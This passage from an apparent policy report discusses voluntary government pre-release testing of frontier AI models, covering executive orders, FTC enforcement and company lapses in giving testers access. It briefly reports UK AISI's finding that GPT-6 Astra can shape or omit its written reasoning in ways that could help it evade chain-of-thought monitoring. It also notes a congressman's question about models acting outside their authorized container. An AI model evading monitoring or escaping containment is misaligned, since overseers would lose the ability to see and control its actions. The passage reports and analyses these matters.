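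There is better evidence that feedback can change a product. In 2025 CAISI showed OpenAI an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the underlying flaws within one business day. During that year's biological tests, UK AISI met OpenAI roughly weekly and looked for weaknesses over repeated rounds. This process works well for flaws with a known fix. A worrying ability is harder to deal with, because the developer may have to retrain the model, restrict who can use it or delay the launch, all of which cost money.

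The institutes published their results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the release, which was too late to warn the public against using the model before it came out. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the joint testing, so readers could check the company's statement against the governments'. Such checks have become harder for American tests since June 2026, when White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models.

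### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary route for models that are unusually good at hacking. Trump planned to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. BGR's managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the rest of the document practically unchanged.

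Under section 3 of the order, as published on the White House website, the NSA director consults other officials and then sets the score on a classified benchmark of hacking ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then jointly choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next.

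The 30 days end on the partners' release date, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, so the public may wait much longer. A developer that gives the government 30 days and the partners another 30 would release the model to everyone else about two months after delivery.

Secrecy makes this hard for developers to plan for. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold. To ask, they must tell the government about an unfinished model. The partners' stage is also vague. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing trusted partners. She wants NIST to write some, and she proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from developers assess models for the NSA.

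CAISI's role is small. The officials who design the scheme must consult the Commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI or its agreements. In a paper published on the day of the signing, OpenAI argued instead that civilian scientists at CAISI should oversee the safety of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A developer with a model that is good at hacking may now face two groups of testers, and the order does not settle whether a test by one would satisfy the other.

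Section 3(c) reassured companies by providing that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials mishandled a model or took too long.

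Section 3(c) also does not stop officials from influencing a launch through requests, even though the government has no licence to withhold. Three weeks after the signing, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out its testing scheme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the rollout would be limited and that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

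### The confidential framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was final but revealed none of its contents. On 4 August the White House went through it with selected companies.

Most of what the public knows comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the underlying files private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and one participant later summed up the definition as the government telling companies, in effect, "you know what I mean".

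This definition is hard to reconcile with the order. A classified hacking test was supposed to determine which models were covered, but "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. At the same time, the framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download. Officials may have reasoned that they cannot control an open model after its release, but that is also a reason to test it beforehand, because its developer cannot take it back.

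The framework is more specific about security. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials also encouraged companies to send models as close to the public version as possible, which should avoid the sort of trouble testers had with the early o1. But a developer with a nearly finished product has less time and less reason to change it.

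The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. An official explained in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the companies were essentially relying on memory. As a result, a company that remembers a promise about, say, protecting its trade secrets has no copy to show an official who remembers it differently.

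Companies that were not at the meeting know even less. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried these companies would stay out because they could not tell what they would be agreeing to. Participants also do not have to identify themselves. CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

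### OpenAI submits Astra

One review is public because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about it. OpenAI had said in June that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In an interview published on 3 September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, stressed that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He called the review "productive" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

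OpenAI released Astra that same day, 30 days after the White House meeting on the finished framework. A full 30-day review under the framework's terms would have had to start on the day of the meeting and would have left no time for trusted partners. Officials may have started earlier, while the framework was still a draft, or needed less time. Neither side has given dates or said who tested the model, what the testers found or whether the NSA director designated it a covered frontier model.

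OpenAI made the documented decisions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, the company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It used its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to rate the model "Critical" for hacking, a rating it had never given before, and to judge the safeguards good enough for release.

The British part of the testing left more of a public record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes UK AISI's study of whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When told to keep this reasoning within a given constraint, Astra did so 93% of the time, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. UK AISI concluded that Astra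 has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had not tested whether the model does so. The institute had limited time and could not finish the tests in which Astra would have acted as an agent.

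## What keeps companies cooperating when no law requires it

A developer that hands officials an unreleased model takes on costs, and in return it gets benefits that are harder to count. Suppose it weighs them before each launch. It will grant access as long as

**B + P > C**

where B is the value of cooperating, P is the expected penalty for refusing (its size times its probability) and C is the cost of access. B covers the testers' expertise, reputation, goodwill in government and a lower chance of strict legislation. C covers delay, leaks and the risk that officials find something unwelcome.

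In this example with invented numbers, a developer expects a government test to delay its launch by five days, at $6 million a day in lost sales. It thinks refusing the test would raise the chance of a strict law by two percentage points, and that such a law would cost it $1 billion, so avoiding that added risk alone makes cooperating worth $20 million. It also sees a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty if it refuses. If it cooperates, it sees a 0.1% chance of a leak costing $5 billion and a 10% chance of a finding costing $100 million.

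| $ million (invented) | Base case | A rival releases first | Milder politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reputation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Goodwill | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower chance of a strict law | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Expected penalty for refusing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **B + P** | **60** | **60** | **42** |
| Delay of five days | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Leak | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unwelcome finding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
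| **C** | **45** | **75** | **45** |
| **Net value of cooperating** | **+15** | **−15** | **−3** |

In the second case, a rival has just released a comparable model, customers are starting to switch, and each day of delay costs $12 million. In the third, politicians have lost interest in regulating AI, so a refusal raises the chance of a strict law by only 0.2 points. Either change makes refusal the better choice, even though the model, the agency and the written agreement are the same.

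The developer could offer a shorter test instead of refusing. In the base case, the benefits to the developer would justify up to 7.5 days of delay. After the rival's release they would justify only 3.75 days, so it might offer officials three. It would probably offer even less, since a shorter test is also worth less to the developer. If officials accept, the agreement survives but they learn less, so access may shrink before it ends.

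The condition also fails for the models that officials most need to see. If the developer suspects its model is dangerous and puts the chance of an unwelcome finding at 40% instead of 10%, C rises to 75 and the developer refuses access.

This is a crude description of a company, because some executives and researchers want outside testing out of worry about what they are building. B could include that motive, but if it included every possible motive, it would be consistent with any decision and could not be used to predict what a company will do.

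### The companies' own interest

Government testers can offer things a developer would struggle to buy. They have classified knowledge of how real attackers work, and they sometimes find flaws the developer missed, as CAISI did when it showed OpenAI an attack in 2025.

In June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and the Hindustan Times reported that the company had talked to administration officials about preserving the center's power. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised CAISI's sophisticated testing and its relationships with the leading companies. White House officials were reining CAISI in at the time, so OpenAI would have had little reason to speak up if it merely tolerated the tests.

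But OpenAI may have wanted a strong CAISI partly because it expected testing by security officials to be worse. The executive order signed that month gave those officials a larger role, and analysts thought companies might worry that the officials would deem a model risky and slow its release. A company with this motive would still support government access, but only in a form it likes.

Established developers might also welcome scrutiny that smaller rivals can't afford. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Voluntary testing does little to keep rivals out, because they can skip it. A company hoping to hold back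 rivals would therefore want testing to become compulsory, and by cooperating in the meantime it would help show that testing is practical.

Competition discourages cooperation. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that Ferguson called it "pretty ferocious" in August 2026 and pointed to near-weekly model releases. Some of the pressure comes from developers outside the American arrangements. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models on some tasks but trailed them overall. Chinese models can also cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), against roughly $4 for comparable American ones. In June, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to models from the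 Chinese company DeepSeek. If customers can leave that easily, a company that delays a release by a few days may lose more than those days' sales.

### The hope of avoiding stricter law

Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The reports didn't cause the agreements, which can't have been negotiated overnight, but companies that saw a mandate coming had a good reason to show that they would cooperate without one.

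The incentive to cooperate to avert a law is strongest when a law is possible but not certain. Cooperation averts nothing if everyone knows that Congress won't act or that it will, though in the second case a company may still hope to influence the details.

Companies also share the benefit of holding off legislation. A developer that refuses a test while its five main rivals cooperate may barely change the odds of legislation, and it still benefits from any delay the others have earned. If all six reason this way, cooperation ends. With so few companies, each refusal at least stands out, provided that someone outside hears about it.

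Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats plan to investigate. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. However, President Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind, and Democrats cannot override a veto without Republican votes. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about a law than they did in the summer, but a law probably won't take effect within months.

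### When a broken promise is illegal

A pledge has no penalty of its own, but a company that breaks one may still violate the FTC Act. Section 5 of that law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements that it has to establish:

1. **A misleading act.** The company said something, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead. The FTC need not show that it actually misled anyone.
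2. **A reasonable consumer.** The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the company. If the claim targets a particular group, such as doctors, it asks how a typical member of that group would understand it.
3. **Materiality.** The point must be likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

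A developer's website might state that CAISI tests all its major models before release. If the developer then stops giving CAISI its models but leaves the statement up, it becomes a false express claim about safety that a hospital choosing a model could reasonably rely on. The FTC's statement also mentions that another agency's findings about a product may be material, so making a general claim of government testing while concealing a bad CAISI result could be deceptive too.

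Most of the promises about access are harder to use in a deception case. A company that promised to share information "as appropriate" can argue that it said nothing false. The FTC also generally ignores "puffing", meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and a claim to be deeply committed to safety might count. The most specific promises are in the testing agreements, but consumers have never seen those terms, so they can hardly have been misled by them.

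A developer can also avoid future deception by deleting the sentence and announcing that it no longer works with CAISI, though customers who relied on the old promise might still have a complaint. The law on deception therefore gives companies a reason not to withdraw in secret, but not much reason to keep cooperating.

Lawyers have argued since the first White House pledge that the FTC can enforce such promises. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* points out that executives affirmed the 2023 commitments publicly at the White House and that some companies repeated them on their websites. The law firm cites the FTC's many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It adds that the states have virtually identical powers,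 so they could also enforce the commitments. These precedents are encouraging, but an AI case would be harder because whether a company's controls are "robust" is a broader question than whether it complies with a defined data programme.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thinks the agency could enforce the 2026 accord in the same way. The signatories do appeal to consumers. In the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies link the accord to building "trust with customers and the public", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the controls should give people more confidence in the technology. A signatory that never hired an auditor would be an obvious target for enforcement. But the accord doesn't promise government access, so even perfect enforcement would only make companies hire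 auditors and set up board committees. It wouldn't give CAISI access to their models.

#### What the FTC can win

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains that the agency long used court injunctions to recover money from first-time violators, until the Supreme Court stopped it in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021. Unless the company has also broken a specific rule or statute, the FTC now has to go through these steps:

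1. It investigates and issues a complaint.
2. The company settles, or an administrative judge hears the case and the commissioners decide any appeal.
3. The FTC issues an order to stop the deception, which generally becomes final 60 days after the company receives it.
4. If the company violates the final order, the FTC can ask a federal court for a civil penalty for each violation.

The maximum civil penalty was $46,517 per violation in 2022 and rises with inflation. One such penalty is small for a large developer, but violations can add up, and Facebook paid $5 billion in a case about an earlier order. The FTC can also seek compensation for consumers after an order, but it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent" (FTC, 2025). It would also have to put a dollar value on the harm to customers, which would be hard if the model missed a government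 test but worked well.

A company that breaks a promise about testing for the first time would therefore probably be ordered to either keep the promise or stop making it. The order matters because it attaches a penalty to a promise that was voluntary. The $100 million penalty in the invented example is still high for a first offence.

#### What the FTC is willing to do

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency, since a new administration may cancel an order that a company signed under the previous one. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Mintz (2026) reports that Ferguson and Mark Meador, then the only two commissioners, voted 2–0 and cited a conflict with the White House's AI Action Plan.

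Broken safety promises fit the kind of case the FTC still brings. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the agency has curtailed enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Trump's position is less clear. After signing the accord, he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

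The next day, 30 September, news broke that the FTC was investigating AI developers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The inquiry also includes METR, the research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents, so a company's outside evaluators may have to answer questions too.

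The FTC had announced no case against either company by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry grew out of incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems, not a missed government test, but it shows that an investigation can hurt a company before anyone proves wrongdoing. Anthropic warned investors that this one could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed.

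### Contracts, exports and the dispute with Anthropic

The government can stop buying a developer's AI or restrict where the developer sells it, and both hurt the developer more quickly than a deception case. In 2026 the Trump administration used both powers against Anthropic.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the government's response. On 27 February, Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared its products a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon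 then ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August, finding that the statute required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. But lawyers warn in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* that officials may now be able to use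 this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

The government's second means of pressure was restricting exports. Straight Arrow News reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop customers abroad from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. An order like this affects a company's sales far more directly than losing one contract. It could also keep a model from UK AISI unless it exempted allied governments.

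Neither action punished Anthropic for refusing a test. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI during the dispute, and CAISI announced the result two months after Hegseth's declaration. Anthropic may have kept cooperating because it valued the testing or because it could not risk a second quarrel with the government, and the agreement is consistent with either motive.

One way to judge how voluntary access is under this kind of pressure is to look at what a company would lose by refusing. A company is free to decline if it would lose only what the arrangement offered, such as the testers' advice or an early chance to be heard in Washington. But if it expects to lose contracts or foreign customers that have nothing to do with the test, its consent is closer to compliance. CAISI's agreements are formally voluntary, but a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might not feel free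 to refuse. Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI "of course" submitted Astra for review could reflect either enthusiasm or a sense that the company had no real choice.

Heavy pressure can also backfire. It raises the expected penalty for refusing, but also the cost of an unwelcome finding, because a developer that shows officials a dangerous ability may give them grounds to restrict its sales. In the invented example, suppose a bad finding could lead to an export order costing $600 million instead of $100 million. The expected cost of a finding rises from $10 million to $60 million, and C rises from $45 million to $95 million. The penalty for refusing would then have to exceed $800 million to restore cooperation at the same 5% probability.

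Clear limits on how officials may use test results would help keep companies cooperating. The Cato Institute asks whether a good audit under the accord would protect a company from legal action, and whether a poor one would lead to fines or a de facto ban from the market. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model needs answers to much the same questions.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

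Economists have studied voluntary programmes in pollution control for much longer than in AI. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for staying out or falling short. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

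Studies disagree on how much of this the programme caused. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, 1999) compared chemical companies that joined with others that did not, correcting for differences between the two groups. It found that joining reduced releases, and that companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the costs of mandatory rules. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law. Without them, the programme no longer appeared to cut emissions in several major industries.

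Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, did worse. The American industry association adopted it in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster, and made it a condition of membership. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. They blamed the lack of explicit sanctions, which let poor performers join to benefit from the code's reputation.

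These results support the idea that the threat of regulation leads companies to join voluntary programs. They also suggest that joining is weak evidence that a company will act on its commitments. But 33/50 and Responsible Care covered far more companies than the handful that build frontier models, and a government can watch a few companies more closely than hundreds. The studies could also compare members with non-members because the law required plants to report toxic releases to a federal register whether or not they had joined. Nobody keeps a public register of which models governments tested, when they got them or for how long, so economists cannot yet make the same comparison for AI developers.

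## How access fails on the company's side

Developers seldom announce that they have stopped cooperating with a government. More often, they have failed to give officials a model, given it to them only after its public release, or given them a less useful version. They have also rewritten the policies that contained their promises, and decided that a promise didn't cover a particular model.

| Kind of lapse | What happens | A documented case |
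|---|---|---|
| Never delivered | Testers don't get the model | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI, 2026 |
| Delivered late | Testers get the model after its release | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and UK AISI, 2025 |
| Delivered in thinner form | Officials get an older model or a sparser report | Mythos 5 and the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2026 |
| Redefined | The company rewrites its policy, so the old promise no longer applies | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 |
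| Out of scope | The company treats the model as one its promise doesn't cover | Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release, 2025 |

### Models that never reached the testers

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving UK AISI their latest advanced models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. A UK Parliament transcript records that Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told MPs the government had secured a "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four companies had not yet provided this pre-release access.

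The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed this in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes its warning that the reports, if true, would undermine the institute's mission. The committee asked the government which models UK AISI had tested before release, what it had found, whether developers had made changes or refused to, and which models the institute had failed to get. It also urged the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

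The UK's AI Security Institute gave a more positive account, writing of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and promising to share more in due course. This doesn't contradict Politico, because a company can engage by holding meetings and negotiating terms without handing over a model.

The government replied to the MPs more than seven months later, on 10 January 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers said that UK AISI was working with several developers but that many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish. A year later, an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government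 doesn't give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The public therefore still has to weigh a press report against a general assurance. The government's silence also hurts companies that kept their promises, since outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that didn't.

The Mythos 5.1 case is clearer because UK AISI commented on it publicly. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit it to UK AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*,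 UK AISI said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Anthropic had not explained its decision when IT Pro asked. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later attributed the decision to a White House request, which the administration has since reversed, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If that is right, the lapse began with the American government, but it still counts as a company-side lapse because Anthropic chose to comply with what was reportedly a request. After the export order in June, the company had good reason to take a request seriously.

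A developer can become more open to private evaluators while a government loses access. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

### Late delivery and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and gave it to UK AISI only afterwards. The company did not answer an earlier press question about government testing, but it confirmed this order to TIME in August, when 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused it of breaking its international pledges.

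Google's safety documents were also late. The company published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so readers couldn't tell whether UK AISI was among them.

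The parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, complained in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI UK released on 29 August. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said its models go through rigorous safety checks during development, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

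This reply is hard to fault word for word, but it leaves out when UK AISI got the model. Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise one has in mind:

- **Seoul, on publishing.** The signatories set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so a late report is not a clear breach.
- **Seoul, on explaining government involvement.** The complaint is stronger here. Google had agreed to explain whether governments took part in its risk assessments, and it took five months to confirm that UK AISI had received this model.
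- **The White House pledge of 2023.** In April, Fortune (2025) judged that the model was almost certainly within the scope of Google's promise to report on its major releases. That promise has no deadline either.
- **Bletchley.** Google had committed to giving UK AISI its latest advanced models before release. If the release date was 25 March, it didn't do so.

The Bletchley commitment gives the parliamentarians a better case on testing than the Seoul commitments they concentrated on. But its exact terms are not public, so Google might be able to point to an exception.

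Other companies also had late or missing reports. TIME noted that OpenAI released Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July and had not published a report by the end of August. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said his group picked Google because DeepMind's London base was close by. The letter is therefore poor evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals.

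Google's cooperation seems to have improved afterwards. In December 2025, the company described an expanded partnership with UK AISI (Google DeepMind, 2025). The MP who questioned Narayan in January 2026 assumed that the institute had received Google's next major model, Gemini 3, before deployment. The complaint may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and the two sides may already have been negotiating.

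### Thinner access

Officials sometimes get a model or a document on time and still learn much less than they need to. The parliamentarians also made this complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the original model card "minimal" and objecting that it gave no substantive detail about external evaluations. Checking only whether Google had published its report would have missed this problem.

The easiest way for a company to give less access to a model is to supply an older version. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1 was out, and ENISA did not have it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA could learn a lot about how such models attack software, but it could not measure whether the newer one was better at it. Anthropic may never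 have promised the agency either model, so this was not necessarily a breach. The American export restrictions in June probably also delayed ENISA's access.

Thinner access is harder to prove than late access. Launch dates are public, so anyone who learns when officials got access can compare the two dates. To show that access has become thinner, an outsider needs to know what officials used to get, and most of those details are unpublished.

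Access can also fall short for innocent reasons. In 2024, testers received a faulty early version of o1, but a finished version would have reached them later. Testers will be disappointed either way unless a company delivers both an early version and the finished one.

### Rewritten safety policies

Each Seoul signatory writes its own safety framework and can drop a commitment in it by editing the document and publishing its reasons.

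Anthropic made the most important rewrite of this kind in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their abilities. Version 3.0 no longer promised this unconditionally. It separated the measures that Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

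Anthropic gave several reasons. Governments had been slow to regulate AI safety, and the political mood had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also argued that no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Its underlying worry was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up no safer.

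These are serious reasons, and the last one is hard to answer while no law binds the other developers. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the original promise, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. Anyone who relied on the 2023 text was relying on a promise that the company could withdraw when it became burdensome.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. In a revision of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

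Both changes mainly concern when a company must hold back a model, so their effect on government testing is indirect. Suppose a framework requires outside testing once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, and officials plan their work around that level. If the company raises the level, its next model may fall just below it, and the company will not have to arrange the testing that officials planned for. Revising a framework can also give governments more information. Version 3.0 weakened the promise on pausing, but it also introduced regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

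Unlike the other four kinds of lapse, a rewrite leaves evidence, because anyone who has saved the old text can compare it with the new one.

### Models outside the promise

A developer can also leave its policy unchanged and decide that a particular model doesn't fall under it. On 3 April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, who leads Google's product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish the results at the production launch, after limited public use and feedback.

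But TIME found that Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi gave this explanation. The parliamentarians wrote that the label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations" and asked for a more common-sense definition of deployment. One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that lets the public find out whether the brakes work.

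The definition of deployment also affects government testing. If deployment starts with the production launch, UK AISI could receive a model weeks after the public and still be doing "pre-deployment" testing, but the same test would be late if deployment starts when ordinary people can use the model. Google didn't explicitly argue that UK AISI's testing could wait until the production launch, but its use of "experimental" allows that argument. An agreement could remove the ambiguity by tying delivery to the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model.

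Models used only inside the company are even harder for governments to access, because most of the commitments on testing and reporting concern public releases. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. One of his questions was how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its "authorized container", the computing environment it was supposed to stay in.

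Anthropic replied within two weeks, but in a follow-up letter Casar (2026) called the response insufficient. He said it did not address that question, did not fully answer most of the others and did not include the logs he had requested. This is only Casar's account, and the company may have had security reasons for keeping its logs private. But a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, so he could do little more than write again.

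### How many White House promises companies kept

These cases don't show how often companies keep their commitments. The fullest count for the 2023 White House pledge is the study by Wang and colleagues. The researchers checked all 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own, for a total of 480 judgements. They used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and left out press reports and leaks. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team discussed the rest until they agreed.

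Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero. The researchers gave Palantir a zero in this calculation but full marks in their detailed table, and using full marks would raise the average to 23%. Either figure is low, but companies have a good reason not to disclose how they guard these files, since the details could help thieves.

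The overall average is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Anthropic received 4 of its 24 points this way. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average across all companies would fall from 53% to about 47%.

On sharing information, the companies did well where the promise was easy and badly where it involved a government:

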